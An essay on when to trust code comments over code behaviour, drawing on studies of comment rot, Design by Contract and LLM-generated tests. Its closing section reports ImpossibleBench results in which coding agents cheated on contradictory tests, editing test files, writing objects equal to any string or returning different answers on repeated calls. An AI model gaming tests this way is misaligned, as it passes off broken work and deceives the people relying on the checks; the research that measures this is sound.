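# Inconsistent code comments and when to trust stated intent over behavior

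## How comments and code come to disagree

A comment is text in a program written for the people, and now the AI models, who read the code. It may record what a piece of code does, what it requires of the rest of the program, or why its author wrote it that way. Large programs contain many comments. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) reported about a million lines of them among the five million lines of Linux. The compiler, which translates source code into something a machine can run, ignores comments, so a comment can contradict the code beside it for years without affecting how the program runs. Software engineers call this contradiction a code-comment inconsistency, and whoever finds one has to decide whether to trust the comment or the code.

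Two comments with nearly the same wording show why it is hard to choose between trusting a comment and trusting the code. In a Linux driver for a SCSI controller, which is hardware that connects disks, a programmer wrote "Caller must hold instance lock!" above a function named reset_hardware. The caller is the code that calls the function, and a lock lets only one thread of a program at a time work on shared data. In the same file, a function named in2000_bus_reset called reset_hardware without holding the lock. In the security code of the Mozilla browser suite, a programmer wrote "Caller must hold cache lock when calling this" above a function named ConvertToSID, but another function, ServerSessionIDLookup, released the cache lock before calling it.

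Tan and colleagues found both mismatches with iComment, a tool that compares comments with code. The Linux developers confirmed that the missing lock was a bug and fixed the code. But the Mozilla developer replied, "I should have removed that comment." The requirement in that comment had lapsed and the code was correct. Tan and colleagues call a comment that contradicts correct code a bad comment.

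A reader who saw only the two comments and the two calls could not have told these cases apart. Checking the rest of the kernel would hardly have helped with the Linux case, because the kernel calls reset_hardware in only two places, too few to show a convention. Developers who knew the code had to settle the matter.

### Three kinds of comment

Both lock comments prescribe something that must hold for the program to work. Other comments describe what the code does, such as "Find out where the IO space is" in Linux. A third kind explains why the code is as it is. One comment change sampled in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) comes from the Apache Cassandra database, where a developer added a comment in 2017 to explain why a variable from 2015 was named "nulls". Many comments mix the three kinds, but the distinction matters because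 what anyone can check depends on it.

Programs can check some prescriptions automatically. If a comment requires a lock before a call, a program can search the possible paths through the code for one that reaches the call without the lock. Tan and colleagues supported twelve forms of rule, all about claiming resources such as locks or about which functions may call which, and in what order. They chose these forms partly because arbitrary rules are hard to verify automatically. The forms could not express conditions, such as "hold the lock if...".

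A rule of this kind may also exist only in the comment. Suppose the code calls a function a thousand times from function A and once from function B. The counts alone do not show that the call from B is an error, because B might be a rare but legitimate caller. The call can be identified as a violation only if someone who knew the intention has stated that the function may be called only from A.

If a description is specific enough to be wrong, anyone can check it by comparing it with the code beside it or by running the code. Tan and colleagues left descriptions out of their checks. They argued that descriptions usually match the code because they sit right next to it, and that even a false one is less likely to lead a programmer to introduce a bug.

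The reasons given in comments mostly can't be checked by running the code. No run of a program can show that its programmer didn't choose a data structure for speed. A check can at most show that the code a comment justified is gone. Wen and colleagues found developers deleting explanations because a code change had removed what they justified.

### Comment rot

A comment often matches its function when both are first written, but later someone changes the function to fix a bug or add a feature. The compiler rejects malformed code, and tests compare the code's results with the expected ones, so a mistake in the code has a fair chance of being caught before release. But as Tan and colleagues put it, "comments cannot be tested to see if they are still valid." Unless the developer or a reviewer remembers to check the comment, the change can pass every test and leave a false comment behind. This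 is called comment rot, and it can also affect the instruction files that AI coding agents read at the start of a session.

Individual cases tend to be mundane. *CCISolver* (2025) introduces the problem with an example from spring-data-mongodb, a library for working with the MongoDB database. Developers changed a method to handle Document objects, but its comment still referred to DBObject. Wen and colleagues describe a developer on the alluxio project who renamed a variable from mIn to mStream. The change touched several methods, but only one had a comment that mentioned the old name, and the developer missed it. The comment was corrected 20 days later.

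In bitcoinj, a developer corrected a misspelled setting that had stopped connection timeouts from working, but an example in one of the comments still had the misspelling. Anyone who copied the example would have brought the bug back.

Besides renaming code, developers can make a comment outdated by deleting or adding code. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Are your comments outdated?*, show a comment in the text editor jEdit that still described deleted code, and another in the JAMWiki project that didn't mention what a developer had just added.

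A comment can become outdated even if the code does not change. In the PSIProbe project, a comment noted that the code supported a version of the Tomcat web server that had not yet been released. The comment became outdated when Tomcat 8.5 came out, but nobody editing PSIProbe's own code would have had a reason to revisit it.

Code can also fall behind a comment, which can cause bugs like the one in Linux. Tan and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that programmers adopt a new assumption, update some of the code and its comments to match, and miss older code that still follows the previous one. The comment is then newer than the code, so a reader who expects comments to be out of date will wrongly blame the comment.

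Some developers try to keep comments from going out of date by leaving less for anyone to remember. In Apache Groovy, a comment listed the Java versions that a parameter could take (1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.4). The developers replaced the list with a reference to the constant that holds the allowed values, so that the comment would stay correct when the next version was added. A developer on JetBrains's Android project moved three paragraphs from a comment at the head of a class, placing each next to the lines it concerned.

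### Comments that were never right

A comment can also be false or nearly useless from the start. In QRCodegenerator, another project Wen and colleagues studied, a programmer copied a comment unchanged from one array calculation to another that worked differently.

Vague wording leaves it unclear whether a comment and its code disagree at all. A comment above a loop in the Linux function pci_seq_start read "surely we need some locking for traversing the list?", but the loop took no lock. A reader could take the comment as a rule or as a doubt its author never resolved. Tan and colleagues reported the mismatch, and the Linux developers confirmed that the comment was right and the code had a bug.

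It is hard to tell which causes are most common. Wen and colleagues collected 3,641 commits (saved sets of changes) whose messages mentioned updating comments or outdated comments, and read a random 500. Of these, 362 did concern comments. In 35, developers corrected a comment that misdescribed the program's logic, but the researchers could not tell whether the comment was wrong from the start or became wrong later. In another 25, developers rewrote a comment to match new logic. These counts depend partly on judgment, since the two people who classified each commit disagreed about half the time and a third had to decide. The sample also leaves out false comments that nobody has noticed.

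### How often programmers update comments

Researchers have mostly studied how comments and code come to disagree through version histories, which record who changed which lines and when. In 2007, Fluri and colleagues examined the histories of three programs, ArgoUML, Azureus and JDT Core. According to Wen and colleagues' summary of the results, source code changes accounted for 23%, 52% and 43% of comment changes, respectively. In 97% of those cases, developers changed the comment in the same revision as the code.

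That last figure sounds reassuring, but it covers only comments that somebody did update. A comment that everyone forgot never enters the count.

Fluri, Würsch and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing the co-evolution of comments and source code*, extended the work to eight systems, some of them closed source. In six of the eight, code and comments changed together in 90% of cases. They report one surprising exception, that developers who changed an API, the part of a program that other code calls, tended to rewrite its documentation only in a later revision. Outsiders depend most on these comments.

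Wen and colleagues studied how often developers change comments when they change code. They took 1,500 popular Java projects from GitHub, with 3.3 million commits in total, and broke the history into about 1.3 billion elementary edits. For each type of code change, they counted how often developers also edited a comment belonging to the same method or the main comment of the surrounding class. To isolate the effect of each type, they used only cases where a method had undergone a single type of change.

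Overall, developers changed the method's comments in 7% of code changes and the class's comment in 13%, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with some comment update, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Wen and colleagues present this as confirming the 2007 findings, but it cannot, because Fluri's team measured the share of comment changes that came with code changes, while the 2019 study measured the share of code changes that came with comment changes.

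The averages hide wide differences by type of change:

| Type of code change | Method's comments also changed | Class's comment also changed |
|---|---|---|
| Variable declaration | 69% | 19% |
| Constructor (code that sets up a new object) | 6% | 83% |
| Method signature (name, inputs and output) | 4% | 68% |
| Selection (if and switch statements) | 14% | 14% |
| Name | 6% | 5% |
| Literal (a fixed value written into the code) | 3% | 4% |

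The low figures for names and literals fit the alluxio and bitcoinj cases. Developers who changed a method's signature also seldom revised that method's own comments in the same commit, which is more worrying because callers have to match the signature. This agrees with what Fluri's team saw with APIs.

The other 80% or more of code changes do not necessarily leave a false comment behind. A developer can make a sorting routine faster, for example, and the comment "sorts the list" will still be true. Wen and colleagues treat these changes only as cases where an inconsistency could have arisen.

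Huang and colleagues studied 22 Java projects and counted only code with an accompanying comment. They report much higher rates. Developers who added or deleted a while loop also changed the comment more than 45% of the time. Huang and colleagues call these comments "outdated", but developers rewrote them in the same commit as the code, so they did not go stale.

Developers sometimes repair comments late. *Suboptimal Comments in Java Projects* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 24 million comment changes from 4,392 repositories and found that about 15.5% were made separately from any change to the corresponding code. The researchers checked some 3,500 of these by hand. About 93% improved a comment that was missing, inaccurate, uninformative or hard to read, so only some of them corrected a false statement.

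Poor comments can stay in code for more than a year. Programming tools often generate an empty comment template for the programmer to fill in. In the same study, the templates that developers eventually deleted on their own had lasted a median of 431 days. An empty template misleads nobody, but it is much easier to spot than a false comment, so there is little reason to expect developers to remove false comments sooner.

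### False comments and later bugs

If false comments mislead programmers, code that contains them should later have more bugs. Ibrahim, Bettenburg and colleagues tested a version of this in 2012 on FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse. They built regression models to predict the number of future bugs in a part of a program, and the predictions improved when they added measures of how developers updated comments. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, bugs were more common when developers departed from their usual commenting habits, for instance by not updating a comment in a subsystem whose comments they otherwise always updated.

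Ibrahim's team counted a change as inconsistent whenever developers altered code without its comment, or the comment without the code. A blog post of the same year, *Relationships about commenting the code and software bugs* (2012), reports the finding that inconsistent cases outnumbered consistent ones two to one in FreeBSD, and takes "inconsistent" to mean "misleading". The definition is too weak to support that reading. A harmless speed improvement that left the comment untouched would count as inconsistent, while a code change that made the comment false would count as consistent if the same commit fixed a comma in the comment.

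Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, tried to measure meaning directly by having a language model, GPT-3.5, judge whether each comment fitted its code. In eight Apache Software Foundation Java projects, they used an established algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the commits that had introduced the bugs. They sampled those commits and an equal number that had introduced no bugs, then compared each with every commit from the preceding seven days. Each commented method that differed between two compared commits became one record.

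Among records with an inconsistent comment, 5,067 belonged to a bug-introducing commit and 3,313 did not, which gives odds of about 1.53. Among the rest, 34,183 did and 33,962 did not, which gives odds of about 1.01. The reported odds ratio is therefore 1.52, and it falls to 1.14 with a 14-day window.

Radmanesh and colleagues describe this as inconsistent changes being "around 1.5 times more likely" to lead to a bug, which overstates it as a description of their sample, where the shares were 60% and 50%. The result is also less steady than the pooled figure suggests:

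- A second table of totals for the same seven-day window has different counts, which give a ratio of about 1.42.
- In one of the eight projects the seven-day ratio is below 1, meaning that inconsistent comments went with fewer bugs. The ratio printed for another project, 2.44, does not follow from its own counts, which give 0.24, so the true number of exceptions appears to be two.
- At 14 days three of the eight projects fall below 1.

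Even a steadier number would still be only a correlation. Intricate code, or code that people change often and in a hurry, is likely to collect both bugs and neglected comments without either causing the other. The researchers in the 2024 study judged each comment as it stood in the commit suspected of introducing the bug, so a developer may have introduced the bug and made the comment false in the same change. In that case, the false comment could not have misled the developer. The researchers also did not establish that the bug was in the method with the false comment, or that anyone had read the comment.

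Evidence of cause has to come from single cases, and Tan, Yuan and Zhou describe a well-documented one from Mozilla in a position paper. Mozilla's function PR_strdup copies a string into newly allocated memory, which code must later release with the matching routine, PR_free. However, the comment beside PR_strdup, in the file nsCRT.h, read "must use delete[] to free the memory", and delete[] belongs to a different system of allocation. A programmer working on another file used PR_strdup and followed the comment, releasing the memory with delete[]. The resulting bug report read "nsCRT.h's comment suggests the wrong De-allocator". The developers switched to PR_free in the next revision and also corrected the comment.

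In this case the false comment contradicted PR_strdup itself but agreed with the calling code, which had been written to match it. A reviewer who compared the comment with the calling code would have found nothing wrong.

Mozilla's networking functions had a similar problem on a larger scale. According to the comment on PR_Write, a thread that calls it "BLOCKs until all the data is written", but whether the thread waits depends on the mode of the socket, the connection that carries the data. Eight functions had comments like this. According to a Mozilla bug report, the comments led "numerous Mozilla developers" to believe the functions always block and to write faulty code as a result. Tan and colleagues report this case, although they had judged comments that describe code less likely to cause bugs than comments that prescribe, and these comments describe. They had assumed that a description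 sits next to the code it describes, but the PR_Write comment was in a header file, which lists functions for other programmers to call and leaves out the code that implements them.

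## The case for trusting what the code does

The developers who misread PR_Write could have found out how it behaved by running it. Many programmers conclude from experiences like theirs that they should believe the code when a comment disagrees with it.

Programmers have long passed this rule on in maxims. Jon Bentley devoted his September 1985 column in *Communications of the ACM* to such sayings, and Humelsine (2023) combined some of his favorites with many others in *Bumper Sticker Computer Science and Software Engineering*. One entry, from Ron Jeffries, is "Code never lies, comments sometimes do." Another, from Andrew Singer, describes debugging as finding out which instructions you actually gave the program, rather than the ones you think you gave. Someone hunting a bug already knows that the program doesn't do what its author intended, so a comment recording that intent may not help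 much. The collection also includes a saying that doesn't support the rule, Norm Schryer's "If the code and the comments disagree, then both are probably wrong."

The best-known statement of this view is in Robert C. Martin's *Clean Code* (2008): "Truth can only be found in one place: the code." An article on freeCodeCamp defends the line by arguing that comments and outside specifications can go out of date, whereas "code always reflects the software's behavior. It defines it."

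Only the code runs, so it alone determines what users get. Code in use has also passed the compiler and usually some tests, neither of which checks comments, and users complain when the code misbehaves.

### Martin and Ousterhout on comments

Martin recommends writing code clearly enough that it needs few comments, for instance by replacing a comment with a well-named function or variable. The second edition of his *Clean Code* has a section on "lying comments" and treats comments as a necessary evil, but it lists several kinds worth keeping, including explanations of intent and warnings about consequences.

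John Ousterhout, who wrote the rival book *A Philosophy of Software Design*, debated the matter with Martin in writing over several months. Ousterhout (2025) announced the exchange in *APOSD vs. Clean Code*, and Martin's second edition includes it as an appendix. Dan Cross, a reader who replied to the announcement, quotes Ousterhout as calling comments "fundamental and irreplaceable".

One of their examples was the heading of a function, addSongToLibrary, which takes a title, a list of authors and a duration in seconds. Martin said, "I cannot imagine how a comment might improve it." Ousterhout asked what format the authors' names should have, and whether the library was in memory or on disk. A programmer with access to the function's code could look up both answers. But the code would show only how the function handles names and storage today, and a caller also needs to know which of those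 details will stay the same.

Another example was a program from *Clean Code* that generates prime numbers. It crosses off the multiples of each prime, starting from the prime's square. Martin conceded that this starting point was mysterious at first and took an hour-long bike ride to work out. The program can start there because it has already ruled out the smaller multiples. Those of 7, for example, are 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, and each also has a smaller prime factor. The code was correct and showed where the crossing-off began, but not why. *The Myth of Self-Documenting Code* argues more generally that most things that seem obvious to one person are not obvious to others.

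Martin also remarked that the compiler doesn't check comments, but Cross replied that tools sometimes do. In the Rust language, programmers can put example code in a comment and have a tool run it as a test, so an outdated example can fail like any other code. Cross also suggested that addSongToLibrary should take an author object instead of text, which would make a comment about the format unnecessary.

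These techniques strengthen Martin's case by moving claims out of comments and into forms that a computer can check. Names don't offer the same protection. A compiler can check that programmers spell sortList consistently, but it can't detect whether a later change stops sortList from sorting. Replacing the comment "sorts the list" with that name moves the claim into the code without making it any easier to test.

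### When behavior becomes the specification

The maxims are about what a program does. A stronger form of the view is that once enough people depend on a program's behavior, that behavior becomes its real specification and so determines what the program ought to do.

Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, observed that if an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. Programmers now call this Hyrum's Law. Suppose a function returns a list of customers, and its author notes in a comment that the order may vary. In practice the list always comes back in alphabetical order, so other programmers display it without sorting it. If a developer trusts the comment and switches to a faster method that returns the customers in a different order, those programmers' code will break. The comment accurately described what the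 author meant to promise, but it was a bad guide to what the developer could safely change.

Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, insists on a rule that kernel changes must not break the programs people run on it. In December 2012, a developer changed an error code in the kernel's media software, and desktop audio programs began to misbehave. When the developer suggested that an application was at fault, Torvalds replied angrily that any kernel change that breaks user programs is a kernel bug.

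The rule protects only behavior that outside programs can see. Kernel developers freely change how the kernel's own parts call each other, and there they may trust a comment over the code, as they did with the missing lock in the SCSI driver. Both decisions are consistent because the Linux rule preserves behavior for the sake of the people who depend on it, and no user program relied on the lock being absent.

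### Why correctness needs an outside standard

If correct behavior meant whatever the code does, no code could be wrong. A function that adds sales tax twice does exactly what it was written to do. To call the result a bug, someone has to compare it with an idea of what the function should do, and that idea has to come from outside the function.

Some faults are obvious without a specification. Crashes and memory corruption are almost never intended, so a testing tool can report either in almost any program. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, point out that without a human to check their work, automatic test generators are largely limited to faults of this kind. These generators miss a wrong price or date, because a program can produce either without any visible error.

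Tests do find wrong prices, but they don't fully answer the objection, because each test depends on someone's decision about which result is correct. A test sets up a situation, runs the code, and checks the result against a test oracle, usually an assertion such as "the total should be 108". If a programmer took the 108 from the tax rules, a passing test is evidence that the code does what the rules require. Confidence in tested code is therefore partly confidence in the intent that programmers stated when they wrote expected values into the tests.

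A tool can also take the expected value from the code itself. EvoSuite and Randoop, two established test generators for Java, run the program and write assertions that match what it did. These assertions, called regression oracles, are good at catching regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. But if the code was already wrong when the tool ran, the assertion records the wrong result as the expected one.

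A small example shows how this locks in a bug. A shop has decided that orders of 50 or more ship free and that smaller orders pay 5:

```python
def shipping(total):
    # Orders of 50 or more ship free.
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The programmer typed > where the rule needs >=, so an order of exactly 50 pays for shipping. A test generator tries the value 50, sees that the function returns 5, and writes:

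```python
assert shipping(50) == 5
```

The test passes, and the boundary case now appears to be checked deliberately. Months later a customer complains, and another programmer corrects the sign. The function now returns 0 for an order of 50, as the shop intended, but the test fails. A failing test usually means that the latest change broke something, so the programmer has reason to suspect the correction. The comment is right, but the original code and the test both contradict it. Someone who counted them as independent evidence would conclude that the buggy behavior was correct, although the test only repeats what the code did.

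### Whether models test for intended behavior

A language model might do better than EvoSuite, because it can read the comment and the function's name and may recognize what shops usually do. Konstantinou and colleagues tested whether models use this advantage. They showed each model a test with either the original Java code or a version in which they had planted a fault, and asked whether the test's assertion was correct. A correct assertion was correct for both versions, because it described what the code should do.

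The table gives the share of correct assertions that each model accepted when it could see the method, its documentation and the surrounding class.

| Model | Original code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44% | 37% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55% | 39% |
| Codestral | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92% | 65% |

Every model accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty. In one case a model rejected a correct assertion on the grounds that the method "is expected to return -2", a value that came from the faulty code. A warning in the prompt that the code might contain bugs didn't change the pattern.

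Konstantinou and colleagues conclude that models mainly capture actual behavior, but their figures support a weaker claim. GPT-5-mini accepted 65% of the correct assertions that the faulty code contradicted. The experiment can't show whether it recognized what the code was meant to do or overlooked the fault. The older models also rejected many correct assertions even when the code was right, so their answers provide little evidence about intended behavior, whether the code was correct or faulty.

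The researchers also had models write their own assertions, but only for correct code. In correct code, actual and intended behavior are the same, so the results can't show which one the models followed.

Konstantinou and colleagues took tests written by developers, with names such as shouldThrowForExistingPath, and replaced the test and variable names with labels like test0 and var0. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points and Codestral's by up to 7, although the code under test had not changed. The models had been relying on the developers' names to determine what the code should do, so they use stated intent when it is available.

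### Tests that preserve faults

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often a model writes tests like the one in the shipping example. They took 145 pull requests, sets of changes that developers submit for merging, from the large Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis).

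The researchers began by planting faults. A program made small alterations to the functions around each change, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another or altering a constant, which produced 60,780 candidates. The researchers threw out any candidate that the project's own tests caught, on the assumption that developers would not have merged it. To exclude alterations that might have made no difference to what the code did, they showed a model the original and the altered function. They kept the alteration only if the model could write, within eight attempts, a test that passed on the original and failed on the altered version.

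Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote a test for each remaining fault. The researchers gave it the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the diff, but not the correct version. It had up to six turns to run and revise each test until the test passed on the faulty code and exercised the changed lines. The researchers then ran every test on both the faulty and the correct code.

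| Result of the generated test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on faulty code, fails on correct code (enforces the fault) | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails on faulty code, passes on correct code (reveals the fault) | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. The rates varied widely between pull requests, but in 92 of the 145, at least one planted fault led to a test that enforced it.

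In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with default settings raised an error. The model wrote a test asserting that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the tests that enforced a fault expected an error. When Charoosaei and colleagues excluded these, tests that enforced a fault still outnumbered tests that revealed one by at least 2.6 to one.

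All of these tests were for faulty code. In a real project, many changes would be sound, so a smaller share of all generated tests would enforce a fault.

The design also favors fault-enforcing tests. The model kept revising each test until it passed on the faulty code or the six turns ran out, so only a test that was still failing at the end could count as revealing the fault. If the model first wrote a correct test, saw it fail and then changed the expected value to match the code, the study recorded the final version. The ratio of enforcing to revealing tests is therefore weak evidence of what the model would have written if nobody had required its tests to pass.

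Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a study without the requirement. They included it because existing test generators also repair or discard tests that fail. So the figures are better evidence about this way of working than about the model's judgment. The study also used only one small model and artificial faults, and many of the detected faults were obvious and unrealistic. But Charoosaei and colleagues cite related work that points in the same direction. In a 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, tests that models generated from faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% otherwise.

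### How long the tests survive

To find out how long fault-enforcing tests would last, Charoosaei and colleagues planted the same fault again after each later pull request and reran the test. They did this for up to 49 pull requests per project, covering at most 14 months. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. Only seven of 2,480 tests began to detect their fault.

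Much of this survival follows from the method. A test that checks for 5 will still check for 5 next year unless somebody edits it, and the researchers restored the fault at every step. No developer saw these tests, so none could question or delete them.

Tests written by the projects' own developers later failed on 36% of the planted faults in SciPy, but on only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. These rates are a better guide to whether the projects would have noticed the faults.

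The researchers also let faults from successive pull requests build up in the same code, up to 24 at once. At the end, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of them. The projects' own tests demonstrably caught 14% to 30%, though the true figures may be higher, because some tests failed only when all the faults were present together. Charoosaei and colleagues describe this as a deliberately harsh stress test, not a model of how faults really accumulate.

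The study also gives a reason not to trust code just because it has been tested. At least 17% of the alterations in SciPy, 19% in Qiskit and 61% in pandas were detectable faults that the existing tests missed. The researchers deliberately picked pull requests with some untested lines, so these figures would probably be lower for well-tested code. Still, all three are mature projects with established tests, and a developer who assumed their merged code must be right would often have been mistaken.

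### Replies open to the view's defenders

Defenders of trusting the code can say that regression tests aren't meant to prove it correct. The test in the shipping example correctly shows that the result for an order of 50 has changed, which is useful, but this doesn't prove the change was wrong. Programmers who take over old, poorly understood code often write such tests so that they will notice if they change its behavior by accident. This is a sound defense of the tests, but someone still has to decide whether each change was an improvement, and the tests don't help with that.

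People who trust only the code could also improve the tests. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend that reviewers check expected values against the specification or the pull request description, and that tools report a failing test as a possible fault in the code. Other tools generate tests from documentation. These measures would help, but the expected values would then come from stated intent, so anyone who adopts them must give up the claim that truth is found only in the code.

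A more promising reply is to limit the view to old, widely used code, because Hyrum's Law applies only where users have had time to build on what a program does. The planted faults were new. Charoosaei and colleagues ran the fault-enforcing tests on the code from before each pull request and found that in 99.8% of comparable cases, the behavior the test protected did not yet exist. Nobody could have come to depend on it, so the results don't count against trusting behavior that has been in use for years.

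Code that has been used for a long time is less likely to have some faults, because users tend to report the ones they run into. Long use is weaker evidence about rare situations. For example, a missing lock does harm only when two threads happen to reach the same data at the wrong moment, so the code can run for years without a complaint.

Old behavior may also be left alone either because it was intended or because it is a mistake that other programs now rely on. If the shop's partners had built their own price calculations around the charge on orders of exactly 50, the shop might sensibly rewrite the comment and keep the charge to avoid disrupting them, even though the original programmer typed the wrong sign. A developer couldn't tell which reason applied by reading the shipping function, because it doesn't record who outside the shop depends on it.

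## The case for trusting what the code was meant to do

The shop's shipping charge on orders of exactly 50 was a bug only because the shop had decided to ship them free. In the course slides *Design by Contract*, Gotshalks gives the extreme case of a program that just prints "Hello world". The program is "neither correct nor incorrect" until someone specifies what it should do.

People who trust stated intent over behavior argue that the word "bug" has no meaning without a statement of what the code is meant to do. They conclude that a mismatch should count against the code until someone has a good reason to change the statement.

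### Anscombe's shopping list

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops with a list from his wife while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists match. If the wife wrote "butter" and the man bought margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the word on her list. But if the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and changing the word is the right correction.

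Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. The shopper has to make the basket fit the list, and the detective has to make the list fit the basket. The word "butter" could appear on either list, so the direction depends on what each person is using the list for, not on its wording.

When a comment and the code disagree, which one is wrong depends on whether the comment prescribes behavior or describes it. The Linux driver comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" set a requirement, so when a function broke it, the developers fixed the function. The comment claiming that Mozilla's PR_Write function always waits was a description, and it was false. The maxim that code never lies is therefore good advice about comments that describe behavior but bad advice about comments that prescribe it.

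A comment's grammar doesn't reliably show whether it describes the code or states a requirement. "Orders of 50 or more ship free" reads like a description, but it states the shop's decision, and the code has to follow it. Programmers who called PR_Write also read its description as a promise. If Mozilla's developers had meant it as one, they would have had to change the function instead of the comment.

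### Turner on what gives a specification its authority

Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, makes a parallel distinction for programs. The example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which a logician can define like this:

Gcd(x, y, z) ⟺ z | x, z | y, and no w > z has both w | x and w | y

In the formula, the bar means "divides", so z divides both x and y, and no larger number does. On its own, this is mathematics with no bearing on any program. It becomes a specification when someone gives it authority over a program, which Turner calls "normative governance".

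One suitable program uses Euclid's method. It divides x by y and keeps the remainder, then divides y by that remainder, and continues until nothing remains. For 18 and 12, the first remainder is 6, and 6 divides 12 exactly, so the program outputs 6. If P(x, y, z) means that the program outputs z when someone enters x and y, the program is correct when

∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z))

Turner then imagines someone who finds the same program on paper and doesn't know the programming language. After running it on several pairs of numbers, this person guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The guess has the same content as the specification, but here it is a theory about the program. If the program returned 3 for 18 and 12, this person would give up the theory, whereas a programmer using the definition as a specification would repair the program.

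Tests or proofs can show whether a text and a program agree, but not which of them should change. That depends on whether someone has given the text authority. This is why the two lock comments, one in Linux and one in Mozilla, looked the same to an outsider.

Turner also describes how specifications gain their authority. Analysts start with a theory of what their clients want, check it in interviews and focus groups, and revise it when they find they were wrong. Once the analysts and clients agree, they adopt the theory as the standard for the software. Turner borrows a phrase from Wittgenstein to describe this change: the empirical claim is "hardened into a rule". The change can go back and forth throughout a project, so a document that has served as the standard may become a draft again.

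### Contracts between caller and routine

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the Eiffel programming language, worked out how programmers could write such rules into the code. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) starts with a contract between a customer and a courier in Paris. The customer must pay 100 francs and hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 meters. In return, the courier must deliver it within four hours. The courier has no obligation to a customer with a heavier package, and can't demand anything that the contract leaves out.

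A routine (a function or procedure) can have the same kind of contract with the code that calls it. The caller's duties are the precondition, and the routine's duties are the postcondition. Meyer's example is a routine that adds a new node to a tree. The precondition is that the new node exists, and the postcondition is that the current node is now its parent and has one more child than before. If a call breaks the precondition, the bug is in the caller. If the precondition holds but the postcondition fails, the bug is in the routine.

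Eiffel can check these conditions while a program runs and raise an error when one fails. Meyer describes this as "checking what the software does against what its author thinks it does". By default Eiffel checks only preconditions, because programmers often call well-tested library routines from new code that is more likely to contain mistakes.

The Linux comment "Caller must hold instance lock!" states a precondition in English. If the developers had written it as a runtime check, the first call without the lock would have raised an error and shown that the caller was at fault.

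The lapsed requirement in Mozilla would have raised an error too, although the code was right. The developers would have needed to correct the contract, even though Meyer writes that a violation always comes from a bug in the software. The check would still have been useful, because they would have had to remove the requirement instead of leaving it in the file to mislead people. Checked contracts reveal disagreements early, but someone still has to decide whether the code or the contract is wrong.

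Meyer's contracts also support Ousterhout's point against Martin that comments can carry information the code can't. Eiffel has a command that produces documentation by removing each routine's body and keeping its header comment, precondition and postcondition. Callers can learn from what remains which details will stay the same, which they can't learn from the body alone. In the example of the customer list that happened to come back in alphabetical order, if a contract hadn't specified an order, the programmers who relied on alphabetical order would have been in the wrong, but their programs would still have broken when the order changed.

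### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, examined what coding agents do when they can pass the tests only by violating the written task. They took 103 hard programming-contest problems from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench and 349 real repair tasks from SWE-bench, which draws on open-source Python projects. They then had a model, Claude Sonnet 4, alter the tests in two ways:

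- In the one-off version, it changed a single expected result. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires the function to reject 7.
- In the conflicting version, it copied a test and gave the copy a different expected result, so that the same call had to return both 4 and 5.

For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that passed with the original human repair or with no repair at all.

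Agents could read and edit the test files, though the researchers told them not to change them. An agent whose solution failed got feedback and could try again, up to ten submissions in all. In the main experiments, the instructions were to follow the specification and, on finding a flawed test, to stop and explain the problem. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the rates were:

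| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |
| o3 | 39% |

The contest problems tempted the models much less. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Claude models usually edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, many of which left the test files untouched. In one Django task, the tests required an error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. In another task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had the program count how often the test called it and return a different answer the second time. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not tricks like these. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

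### What the wording of the instructions changed

Zhong and colleagues also tried four sets of instructions on the conflicting contest problems. In the loosest, they asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. In another, they asked it only to follow the specification. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either set. In the strictest, they asked the model to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code to pass. GPT-5's rate then fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

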